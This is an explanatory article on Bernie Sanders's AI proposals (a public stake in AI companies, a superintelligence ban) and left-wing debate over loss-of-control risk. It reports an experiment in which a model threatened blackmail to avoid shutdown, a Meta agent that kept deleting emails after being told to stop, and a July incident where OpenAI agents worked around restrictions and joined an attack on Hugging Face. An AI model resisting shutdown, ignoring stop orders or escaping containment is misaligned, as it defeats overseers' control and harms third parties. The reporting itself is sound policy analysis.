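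Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put more emphasis on ordinary taxes. If AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, he would consider a basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or higher taxes on investment gains. Anthropic has also proposed national funds with stakes in AI, which Sanders cites as support for his bill. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI endorsed taking half the stock. The Elon Musk remark quoted in the bill is about government checks and doesn't mention a fund.

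Greg Casar is a sponsor of another plan, a House proposal to tax large AI companies on their revenue or on their tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that the tax rate would rise automatically with unemployment and that the money would create jobs in fields such as housing construction.

| Proposal | What companies would pay | Compulsory? | Would the public get votes? |
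|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Half their stock | Yes | Yes |
| Altman | 5 percent of their stock | No | Not settled |
| Trump administration | Stock, amount undecided | No | Not settled |
| Amodei | Cash taxes if job losses are large and permanent | Yes | No |
| Casar | Cash tax that rises with unemployment | Yes | No |

### California's billionaires' tax

Governments can also tax the companies' owners instead of the companies. California's Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 percent of net worth on the state's billionaires, who could have chosen to pay over five years. To discourage them from moving away, it applied to billionaires who lived in the state on January 1, 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *California billionaire’s tax qualifies for the November ballot*. SEIU-UHW, a health care workers' union, sponsored it in response to federal health care cuts, and Sanders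 spoke at the campaign's launch.

California voters rejected the Prop 40 billionaire tax in November 2026, after opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one (LAist, *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax*, 2026). Google co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave $102 million to the group leading the opposition (Backus, *California Prop 40 results*, 2026). The union plans to try again in 2028.

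The defeat suggests that anger at billionaires doesn't easily turn into majority support for taxing their wealth, even in a heavily Democratic state. It is weaker evidence about a federal tax, which is harder to escape by moving. Passing the tax would not have made AI easier to control, because Brin would have had less money but Google's managers would have carried on as before.

### What public directors could stop

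Unlike a wealth tax, Sanders's bill would put public representatives on AI companies' boards. A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the public's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. Its five goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Shareholders could not sue directors for putting these goals ahead of profit.

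Public directors could help prevent loss of control because they can ask about systems that a company uses only internally, which the moratorium bill's product reviews might miss. After the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, for example, they could have pushed for a halt until the company had better monitoring. The commission could also hire its own technical experts and pay them from the fund.

But half the votes may not be enough to stop anything. A tie defeats a plan that needs the board's approval, but if managers can go ahead without asking, the public directors need at least one private director to join them to stop it. Even a majority can fail, as when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he was back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

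Much would also depend on the commissioners. The bill's official summary lists a member with "AI safety expertise", but the bill itself requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI. A former executive of an AI company could qualify two years after leaving. Another member would represent "public safety or national security", and a national security official might want American companies to go faster to stay ahead of China. The president would choose all seven commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. Republicans held all three offices when Sanders introduced the bill.

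The bill would also make it harder to slow down a race between AI companies, because it bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate how competing companies behave. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to its rivals, so safety advocates would want a common owner to make all of them pause together. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the rule, since every public director would have the same goals. If the rule did work, it could prevent a joint pause, which is what would help most. Congress could fix this by adding an exception for safety.

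The bill might slow frontier AI by making money harder to raise. This is an inference from its text, and Sanders presents the bill mainly as a way to share wealth and control. Selling shares to pay for new data centers would become much more expensive, and companies like Google and Meta could no longer simply use their advertising profits to pay for AI. They could still borrow, but lenders would probably be cautious during a forced breakup. A delay would give safety researchers more time, though companies short of money might also spend less on safety.

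### A public that lives on dividends

Owning AI stock could make the government less willing to restrict AI. When OpenAI proposed that the government take a 5 percent stake, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted that this would give the government a "vested interest" in decisions about whether to limit a model's release. The government had made such a decision only days earlier, when it delayed one of OpenAI's models. DeHaven argues more generally that the government can't be neutral toward companies it partly owns, because it also buys from them, taxes them and investigates them.

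Voters could develop the same conflict of interest, though this too is an inference, and nobody has tested it with AI stock. If a pause cut share prices in half, a family of four would lose about $2,000 a year. Most families could probably accept that to avoid a catastrophe, if they believed the danger was real. But they would notice the smaller check immediately, while experts would still be arguing about the danger.

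The conflict would get worse if the fund succeeded. Sanders hopes it will eventually help pay for health care, education and housing. If AI had also taken many people's jobs by then, those people would depend on the fund most when AI was most capable and a pause might matter most.

Private owners already want growth, and they have much more money at stake than any household would. Public directors with a duty to consider safety would therefore probably be more careful than the companies' current directors. But they would be a poor substitute for a regulator with no financial interest in AI, and if Congress created both, it would do better to keep them separate.

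Congress could reduce the conflict by having the fund gradually sell its AI stock and buy shares in many other industries. Norway invests its oil money this way so that its people don't depend entirely on oil. Americans' payments would then depend less on how fast AI grew, but the public would also give up the votes that were supposed to let it say no to AI companies.

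## How did loss of control become part of Sanders's program?

Sanders took the fear of losing control of AI from scientists he sought out and added it to his existing case against billionaires. In February 2026, he gave it a few paragraphs in a speech that was mostly about jobs. By September, after OpenAI's agents had got onto the internet by themselves, he was proposing prison terms for building superintelligence. His bill would ban superintelligence, but that is very hard to recognize before it exists, so most of the bill's practical effect would come from a pause on large models and the licensing that followed.

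### Before and after California

Late in 2025, Sanders still talked about AI mainly as a threat to people's incomes. The Independent quoted him asking how people would feed their families "if there are no jobs". In a CNN interview on December 28, he said he was "fearful of a lot" about AI (*Bernie Sanders criticizes AI as ‘the most consequential technology in humanity’*, 2025), but he kept bringing up the people behind it. McLaughlin (2025) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders* that he argued the billionaires driving AI wanted profit and power and cared much less about the public's well-being.

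He went to California in February with much the same questions. VTDigger's *Bernie heads to California to talk AI with tech leaders* (2026) reported that, on a press call before the trip, he wondered whether the industry's leaders were really "staying up nights" over what AI would do to working people. He planned to meet AI executives and hold a town hall at Stanford with Ro Khanna. He also visited safety researchers in Berkeley and released a video afterward.

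On February 25, Sanders gave a Senate speech that appears in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most of it was about jobs and the very rich, but he now said he was "deeply concerned about the existential threat posed by AI". Researchers in California had told him that the companies were building a plane while flying it, and Hinton and other experts had told him there was "a real chance that human beings could lose control to AI". Sanders admitted that this might sound like science fiction. He seems to have been most struck that the people who make AI admit they don't fully understand how it reaches its decisions.

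The trip wasn't the only influence on Sen. Bernie Sanders, because Hinton had also talked to him, but Sanders had sounded quite different on the press call about two weeks earlier. His remedy was still a halt to new data centers, which was also his answer to job losses and electricity bills, and he told the Senate that he would soon introduce legislation for one. When he introduced it in March, his office presented it as a way "to ensure the safety of humanity".

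### The April panel

On the evening of April 29, Sanders hosted a discussion at the Capitol that was almost entirely about loss of control. It ran for about 75 minutes and he livestreamed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). He began with jobs, lonely teenagers, surveillance and elections, then said that another development could be "even more frightening". He said the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes".

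Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* has the full transcript. Sanders asked whether Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who organized the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, said Hinton was "sugarcoating it". He argued that humans run the zoos because they are the smartest species, and that companies are trying to build something smarter.

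Tegmark's career was better evidence than the zoo. His group had worked for years on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior by studying its internal workings. He told Sanders that he had given up that work because companies were much closer to building something uncontrollable than researchers were to understanding it. He also described an experiment in which a model learned that an executive planned to shut it down, found evidence of the executive's affair in company emails, and threatened to reveal the affair. The experiment is good evidence that a model can come up with blackmail by itself, but much weaker evidence about how often one would do so outside a test.

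He proposed ordinary regulation. A health inspector can close a sandwich shop that has rats in the kitchen, he said, but nobody can stop a company from releasing a superintelligence it doesn't know how to control. If companies had to meet safety standards before selling a product, they would put more effort into AI that cures cancer, because such AI would be easier to get approved.

David Krueger, who works on AI at the University of Montreal, gave the clearest account of how people could lose control. Companies are building agents that can work for long periods without supervision, so the agents need the right goals. Researchers can't reliably give them those goals, and can't yet check whether they have succeeded. An agent with the wrong goal would also have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since it couldn't achieve anything once it was off. Krueger put the chance of catastrophe above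 50 percent if governments did nothing.

His example was an agent at Meta that a researcher had asked to tidy an inbox. It began deleting all the emails and kept going as the researcher repeatedly ordered it to stop. The example illustrates the first part of his argument well, since the agent had more freedom than anyone could supervise. It doesn't illustrate the part about self-protection, which would make a mistake impossible to correct.

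Zeng Yi, who leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined by video. He said nobody had scientific evidence or a practical method for keeping superintelligence safe. He also worried about existing AI, because people think it understands them when it only processes information. His institute had sorted AI's dangers into 94 classes and found a human counterpart for each, so he called AI "a mirror" of the people whose data it learns from.

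Zeng also argued that completely safe AI may be impossible, citing Kurt Gödel's and Alan Turing's proofs on the limits of mathematics. Those proofs don't fully support the claim. Turing showed that no single procedure can predict what every possible program will do, but engineers may still be able to prove useful things about a particular program. Zeng's practical conclusion, that researchers should make AI as safe as they can before making it more powerful, doesn't depend on the proofs.

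Zeng disagreed with Krueger about where superintelligence might lead. He said that if humans learned to treat weaker species better, they might be able to build an AI that was "super altruistic" toward humans. He therefore wanted to stop superintelligence until scientists knew how to make it safe, whereas Sanders later proposed banning it forever.

Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, spoke mostly about governments. Broadband Breakfast reported that all four panelists thought Hinton's warning was justified, but in the transcript Sanders asked Xue a different question: whether countries were responding well. Xue thought they weren't, because the risks are uncertain, technology moves faster than rules, and rivalry between the major powers gets in the way. He called the idea of a US-China race inaccurate and suggested that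 the two countries work together on safety standards. According to Zeng, Xue had also joined him and Tegmark in a statement against superintelligence.

Xue said that China makes rules quickly, revises them often, and avoids heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public. He also praised voluntary commitments by Chinese companies. Sanders could find support in these remarks for talking to China, but very little for the long prison sentences he later proposed.

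Critics objected to the guests. Fox News said that Sanders was facing scrutiny for "cozying up" to Chinese officials, The Washington Post's editorial board called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat was letting any other country set the global standard. Sanders had already answered on the panel that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev were enemies who agreed that a nuclear war would be bad for both of them. Tegmark added that they hadn't needed to trust each other, because each knew that the other didn't want to die.

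That comparison works only if both governments believe that whoever builds superintelligence will lose control of it. A president who expects to control it has good reason to race. At the United Nations in September, Donald Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

### "Stand by your word"

In August, Sanders wrote to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg and told them to pause AI development. "Stop building machines that humans cannot control," he wrote, as quoted by Common Dreams. If they didn't act, he and his colleagues would introduce legislation to make them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* (2026). He was still pressing his older theme two weeks later in *Sen. Sanders seeks Vermonters’ views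 on AI, robotics technology* (2026), where he opened a letter to his constituents by naming the wealthy men who were pushing AI.

The letter asked the executives to "stand by your word" because their companies had made promises about stopping development. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office listed these promises on September 3, when he and Greg Casar announced their bill. Meta had said it would "stop development" and OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders's office argued that events such as the July incident at OpenAI had met these conditions.

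Sanders has a good case against OpenAI, because a company that takes two weeks to discover what its agents are doing can't say with much confidence that its safeguards work. But the companies' promises are conditional, and the companies decide whether the condition has been met, so no executive has to admit breaking one. Casar complained that leaving safety to each company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

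Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

### What the bill would do

Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act itself on September 23. It combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause:

- **The ban.** Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence.
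- **The pause.** Work on advanced AI would stop at once. The bill's official summary defines this as any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.
- **Licensing.** After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that it would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.
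- **Monitoring.** The department would watch frontier models at every stage for dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown commands, and supervise their removal. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.
- **Penalties.** People who broke or evaded these rules could get up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty", a term that usually means the government dissolves the company.
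- **Diplomacy.** The department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and US policy would use export controls to the same end.

This is a much better design for preventing loss of control than the data-center moratorium, whose review covers finished products. Under this design, the government would see plans before training began and could keep watching afterward.

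The length of the pause is hard to predict. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and the department took over most of its agencies the following March, but those agencies already had staff and rules. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to hire people whom AI companies pay extremely well. The president would also have a lot of influence over when the pause ended, and could shorten it by filling the posts quickly and issuing loose rules, or prolong it by leaving a few posts empty.

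The pause would also cover new models that are well behind the frontier. In February, Sanders told the Senate that training the most advanced models would soon take 10²⁷ calculations, a hundred times the bill's threshold of 10²⁵. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates, the leading models would have passed the threshold nearly three years before reaching 10²⁷. Over time, the threshold would also miss some dangerous models, as engineers learned to get the same abilities from less training.

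### Can anyone apply the definition before a model exists?

The definition changed between the announcement and the bill. The September 3 summary included systems that only matched human performance, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to Stan, the text unveiled on September 23 instead covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity.

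The first wording could have covered a product already on sale. OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as a person. If he was right, Astra arguably matched human performance.

Requiring a system to beat humans may not set a much higher bar. The bill's definition of superintelligence is very close to the goal in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so the ban would arguably outlaw what the company was founded to build.

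Even for a finished model, whether it counts as superintelligent would depend on which humans an inspector compared it with. Suppose a model does better than the average professional at 80 out of 100 kinds of work, but better than the best specialists at only 30. It is superintelligent by the first comparison but not by the second. The result would also depend on who chose the 100 kinds of work, since a list full of mathematics and programming would favor the model.

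Developers can't test a model before training it. They can estimate fairly well how much a larger model will improve on average, but often can't tell which new abilities it will have. An engineer could start work on a model that everyone expected to fall short of the definition and end up with one that met it. A prosecutor seeking a 20-year sentence would then have to persuade a jury that the engineer had been developing superintelligence all along.

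The second half of the definition is even harder to test. No one can safely let a system try to disempower humanity, so inspectors would have to rely on smaller tests of skills such as hacking and persuasion. Krueger told the April panel that researchers can't guarantee they would detect a model that was thinking about turning against them. And if a system could overthrow the government, officials sent to destroy it would probably arrive too late.

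Sanders and Casar partly deal with this problem through what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, and modify its own functions. Inspectors could test for them long before a model surpassed humans at most things.

But some of these precursors already exist. Sanders told the Senate in February that AI "can lie" and "can even blackmail". Krueger said that leading companies use AI to write almost all of their code, and it isn't clear whether a model that helps program its successor is modifying its own functions. Casar described the bill as banning systems with these characteristics, while Stan presents self-modification as a warning sign for regulators to watch. The difference matters because a strict ban on systems that can deceive people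 might cover every major chatbot.

The 10²⁵ threshold has none of these difficulties. Before starting a training run, a company knows roughly how much computing it will need, and an inspector can check the figure against the size of the data center. The threshold is a crude measure of danger, but an engineer would know in advance what was legal. Congress could make the ban more enforceable by adding a second, higher compute limit, above which nobody could train a model.

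### Who supported it and who objected

Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, thought the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Scholz said he was not speaking for his employer.

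Two engineers' views don't show what most of their colleagues think, but these two were supporting a bill that could stop their own work and send them to prison if they continued it. That makes it hard to accuse them of exaggerating the danger to sell a product, a common complaint about their bosses.

The bill had little support in Congress. The September 3 announcement named no sponsors besides Sanders and Casar, and Fortune considered it unlikely to pass while Republicans were in control. Curi reports that Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's newly elected Democratic senator, has backed similar proposals.

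Some critics share the fear of losing control of AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but wanted "a more measured approach". Earlier that month, Steinhauser had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. Casar acknowledged that others, including people in the tech industry, objected to stopping American companies before such a deal existed.

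The bill calls for an agreement, but American companies would have to pause even if no one signed one. Sanders and Casar released the text during Xi's state visit to Washington, when Trump was telling the United Nations he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Khanna, who had appeared with Sanders at Stanford, asked only for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". That would be easier to get, and countries would probably need inspections anyway before they could trust each other to observe a ban.

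### The December speech

When Sanders declared AI a national emergency on December 2, he still warned about jobs, privacy, democracy and children. But he also said he had grown "increasingly terrified" of AI becoming smarter than people and saw "a real possibility that AI could escape human control". Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Sanders said he was not an expert and urged Congress to listen to those who were.

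Sanders had more experts to cite than in February. Besides Hinton and Amodei, Curi lists AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI Foundation board member Paul Christiano, and more than 1,000 scientists. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written a few weeks earlier that it was hard to imagine keeping control of AI that could improve itself without limits. Wang's warning is especially useful to Sanders because Meta is one of the companies trying to build superintelligence.

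The weakest evidence in the speech was a series of outages in November that disrupted banks, air travel, email and an internal system at the National Security Agency. Sanders suggested that they might be "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns" in finance, health care, transportation and other services. But the Associated Press reported that month that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. AI may have contributed indirectly, though not because anyone lost control of it. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on the rush to patch software flaws, many of which AI had found.

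Sanders had much better evidence in the July incident than in the outages, because the agents' messages show them working around human restrictions. The outages were more familiar, since far more people have missed a flight than have heard of an AI agent. But if listeners later learn that the outages had ordinary causes, they may trust the rest of the warning less.

He also compared AI with toys and food, saying that the government investigates a toymaker whose product kills a child and that states shut down restaurants that make customers sick. But in both cases officials act after someone has been hurt, and if AI escaped human control, there might be no chance to act afterward. His bill requires approval in advance, which is closer to how governments treat new drugs.

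Sanders acknowledged that the experts' fears might turn out to be misplaced, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry". That is a reasonable way to think about extinction, because even a small chance of it is an enormous expected loss. His argument would be more persuasive if he also described the possible harms of a pause, such as delayed medical treatments. Casar, who talks about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, has at least said that the bill wouldn't pause every AI system.

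### Why Sanders blames the same people for both dangers

The September announcement of the bill combined the two themes in a promise to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". Sanders had set out most of the reasoning in a February speech. He argued that the richest people in the world are paying for AI because it will make them richer and more powerful, and that they want to replace workers in general, quoting OpenAI's charter as evidence. He also said that nobody should race to be first to eliminate millions of jobs or "to build an AI that destroys the planet".

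In April, Krueger gave a technical reason to connect automation with loss of control. An AI system that completely replaces an employee has to work for long periods without supervision, and such a system is also the hardest to stop if its goals are wrong. Companies save money by cutting the supervisors who check the work, but they may also lose the people who would notice that something had gone wrong.

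Tegmark called this the "race to replace". In his account, companies first use AI to replace companions and workers, then the people who make decisions, because anyone who keeps a human in charge falls behind a competitor who doesn't. Eventually nobody needs humans for anything. This argument suits Sanders because it treats losing jobs and losing control of the world as stages of one process, so he can tell a truck driver worried about work and a computer scientist worried about control that they have the same problem.

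Layoffs and loss of control are somewhat different problems, because the owners' interests differ. An owner who replaces a workforce gets richer, but an owner who loses control of a superintelligence loses everything along with everyone else. Greed therefore explains the layoffs better than it explains reckless AI development. It can still explain some of the recklessness, since an owner would keep much of the profit from success while the whole world shared the harm from failure. Competition probably explains more, because each company can tell itself that a less careful rival would build the same thing anyway.

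When Sanders asked Krueger what was keeping governments from cooperating, Krueger blamed a lack of awareness and will and didn't mention the rich. If he is right, replacing the owners wouldn't be enough. A government laboratory whose scientists earned ordinary salaries would face the same unsolved problem if it built the same machine. The bill's ban accordingly applies to any "person or entity", however little money they stand to make.

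## Does the rest of the left share the fear of losing control?

Most of the American left doesn't see loss of control as the main problem with AI, and some of it thinks the danger is imaginary. Some academics and writers regard superintelligence as a story AI companies tell to attract money. Others accept that AI is powerful but object mainly to who owns it. Sanders and Casar also fear extinction, and Ro Khanna joined them in September 2026. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who may inherit much of Sanders's following, wants to stop data centers, but in August her office wouldn't say whether she wanted to stop AI.

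### "It's made up"

Sanders's April panel dismayed some people who had long admired him. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, the research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, played clips from it on their podcast a few days later. In that episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), their guest Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University, agreed that it would be bad if a superintelligence wiped out humanity, "but it's not happening, because it's made up." Bender thinks nobody will ever build a superintelligence.

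Their main objection is that the fear excuses the people responsible for AI. Maréchal pointed out that when governments negotiated over nuclear weapons, nobody talked as though the bombs made decisions. In her view, talk of an AI takeover moves the blame from the people who build, sell and profit from AI to a machine that doesn't exist. Hanna added that what an AI system can do depends on which critical systems somebody connects it to, so whoever makes that decision should answer for it. Maréchal would rather hear Sanders talk about the tech industry's hold on the Trump administration, immigration raids and the war against Iran, all of which are already hurting people.

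The July incident at OpenAI is a hard case for this view. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of the supposedly isolated agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff were responsible for the weak isolation, as Maréchal would insist. But safety advocates worry about how to stop the next group of agents, and holding the company responsible doesn't explain how to do that.

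Bender's skepticism comes from a theory of language, which Dan Kagan-Kans explains in *The left is missing out on AI*, a February 2026 essay in the AI newsletter Transformer. On this theory, knowing what a word means involves connecting it to something in the world. A language model learns only from text, so Bender argues that it "cannot in principle" learn meaning, however good its sentences become. Her 2021 paper with Timnit Gebru and others called such models "stochastic parrots" and has about 8,000 citations.

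Kagan-Kans notices that, because of the words "in principle", no improvement in what models can do would count as evidence against the theory. The theory also shows less about the risk of losing control than its followers suppose. Bender described AI agents on the podcast as text machines hooked up to other software, so that they take random actions in the world. Even if that's all they are, people might be unable to stop them. Bender herself made fun of Tegmark's comparison with a zoo by pointing out that plenty of viruses and bacteria can kill us, and they don't understand anything either.

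Bender and Hanna had a stronger case when they asked for evidence. They dismissed the blackmail experiment as interactive fiction, in which Claude, Anthropic's model, continued a story that researchers had set up. That is a fair warning against treating the result as a record of what models do at work. Hanna also objected to using SWE-bench, a programming test, as proof of rapid progress. Scores had risen from 2 percent in late 2023 to 93.9 percent, but she doubted that they measured ability to do real work, and Bender suspected that models had seen the answers during training. OpenAI had already abandoned the main version of the test in February, partly because models had seen some of the problems, as Epoch AI later reported.

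But other tests have since replaced that one, and the evidence of progress no longer depends on it. When Krueger told the panel that companies were using AI to automate their own research, Hanna called it "bullshit". In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This doesn't show that AI can do research alone, but it supports Krueger's account more than Hanna's.

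Maréchal also claimed an "overwhelming scientific consensus" that the fear of superintelligence was "cuckoo", but there is no such consensus. Hinton and Bengio, who helped invent the methods that today's models use, both think the danger is real, while many other researchers disagree with them.

### A sales pitch or a way out

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, gave the best-known version of the argument about money. In a speech he published in December 2025, "The Reverse-Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI", he called AI "just a word guessing program". He argued that tech companies have to convince investors that they will keep growing, and that AI is the latest story they tell to do so. In his account, employers believe the story, fire productive workers and replace them with bad software. When the bubble bursts, he expects the software to disappear and the workers to be hard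 to rehire.

Kagan-Kans finds it odd to believe both that AI threatens jobs and that it can't do them. Doctorow's account is more coherent, because managers do sometimes buy software that doesn't work. But his account becomes less likely the longer they keep paying for the software. Kagan-Kans notes that leading AI companies' revenues were growing five- to tenfold a year, and that ordinary people had adopted ChatGPT faster than any earlier consumer technology.

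The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, makes a related case in *The AGI Mythology*. It describes the promise of transformative AI as central to the companies' pitch to investors. On this view, a warning that AI could take over the world is also an advertisement for the technology's power.

By September 2026, OpenAI had paused some of its training, and executives were talking about slowing down. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the real reason might be how much money OpenAI and Anthropic were spending. They thought Congress could rely on existing laws and didn't need to panic.

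Companies can exaggerate a danger to attract investors, then use it as an excuse when investors lose patience. But a theory about motives that can explain both racing ahead and slowing down is very little evidence about whether the danger is real. It also doesn't explain why Sanders believes the warnings. One reader replied to a later article in Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* that people understand Sanders isn't trying to promote big tech when he talks about extinction.

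### Powerful, and in the wrong hands

Another part of the left leaves the question of superintelligence open. In *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, Kelly Hayes suggested that AI could transform society even if it worked rather badly. Her guest was Brian Merchant, who wrote *Blood in the Machine*, a book about the Luddites. Merchant doesn't think AI is useless, and told a Carnegie Endowment podcast that it can write code. A company can use even a mediocre system to push down wages or watch its staff, so critics like him can oppose what employers do with AI without predicting how good it will get.

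Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, apply this reasoning to the fight over data centers. (This Sanders is Nathan E. Sanders, not the senator.) They think local complaints are legitimate but worry that focusing on buildings distracts from what they consider the larger problem, the power of AI companies and their political and financial influence, which a town doesn't reduce by defeating a data center.

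People who think this way can work with safety advocates on some laws, such as those requiring companies to reveal what their systems do. But they would judge a law by whether it took power away from the companies. They might see a license to build frontier AI as a government-approved monopoly, even if safety advocates saw it as progress.

### Was the left "missing out"?

Kagan-Kans's essay started an argument about whether the left understood AI. He quoted The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and the literary magazine N+1 describing language models as machines that predict or rearrange text and can't think. He compared this with how some conservatives once dismissed climate change. Carbon dioxide matters because of how it absorbs heat, even though it makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere. Similarly, "it only predicts the next word" sounds reassuring only if one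 ignores what a system has to learn to predict well.

The comparison with climate change works for the mechanism but not for the state of the science, because climate scientists had largely agreed about the cause of warming, while AI researchers still disagree about superintelligence.

Kagan-Kans also offered some sympathetic reasons for the left's doubts:

- The tech industry had spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrency, which the left-wing policy writer Matt Bruenig considers useless for producing anything.
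- Executives say that their product might destroy the world and then build it, so outsiders conclude that they can't mean it.
- Researchers who expect rapid progress tend to leave universities for companies, where the compute is. People who trust academics more than companies therefore hear mostly from the doubters.

Merchant replied in his newsletter with *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. Polls showed that Americans were more worried than enthusiastic about AI, local coalitions were blocking data centers, and laws to restrain AI had majority support in states such as New York, Colorado and California. When actors and screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to stop studios from using AI against them, the public cheered. Merchant credited much of this to criticism from unions, environmental groups and left-wing artists. He suspected that people who accused the left of ignorance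 wanted to change the terms of a debate they were losing. Aftermath, a site about games and culture, later repeated his complaint that most of this discussion serves as advertising for AI.

The two writers were mostly arguing about different things. Kagan-Kans asked whether left-wing intellectuals understood the technology, and Merchant asked whether the public shared the left's objections to it.

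Events since then have supported Kagan-Kans's view of the technology. In the fall of 2025, N+1 had predicted that AI's progress, "already slowing", would stall. Within weeks, three companies released much better models, and AI has kept improving since. Kagan-Kans acknowledged that the investment bubble could still burst, but doubted that a crash would stop AI development. The belief that AI was "hitting a wall" persisted after the evidence no longer supported it. In Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #162*, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, said that the belief was still common on Bluesky, in universities and among center-left policy people.

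Merchant was right about the public. By August, a Fox News poll found that 70 percent of voters opposed an AI data center in their community. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74 percent of Americans said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies and 91 percent wanted safety guardrails. But his examples of the left's influence concern jobs, energy or the use of people's work without consent. He credits the AI companies' own chief executives with spreading the fear that AI might escape control.

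Kagan-Kans's claim that the right was more alert than the left has held up less well. Seven months later, the bill to ban superintelligence came from Sanders and Casar. Kagan-Kans had partly allowed for this by writing that left-of-center politicians took AI more seriously than left-wing intellectuals did. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, told him this was because politicians meet the public every day and hear people's worries about what AI can do.

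Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, mostly sided with Kagan-Kans, although her California group, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning organizations working on AI. She argued that it doesn't matter politically whether AI is about to match human intelligence, because it is already changing society and the left needs something to say about that. She thought the left owed much of its success to the industry's bad behavior, and that the left's own message, full of phrases like "algorithmic bias", lacked "soul". She thought conservatives and religious leaders were doing better at answering people's questions about what it would mean to be human when machines could imitate them.

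Bracy changed her mind about possible allies at a conference in New Orleans that the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, organized for people from "Bernie to Bannon". The others in the room included religious leaders and parents whose children had died after using chatbots. She had met almost none of them before, but found that they largely agreed, and together they wrote a "Pro-Human AI Declaration". She also complained that safety groups have more money than groups like hers and seem to save their harshest criticism for the left.

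### Fearing both the owners and the machine

Sanders wasn't the first socialist to worry about extinction. An earlier cover story in Jacobin, a socialist magazine, argued that the left was giving up its chance to shape AI. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI* recounts hearing from left-wing friends that capitalism is the real superintelligence with the wrong goals, and calls this "not exactly reassuring". If governments already struggle to stop companies from pursuing profit at other people's expense, they would find it even harder to stop a machine that pursued a goal much faster and more cleverly.

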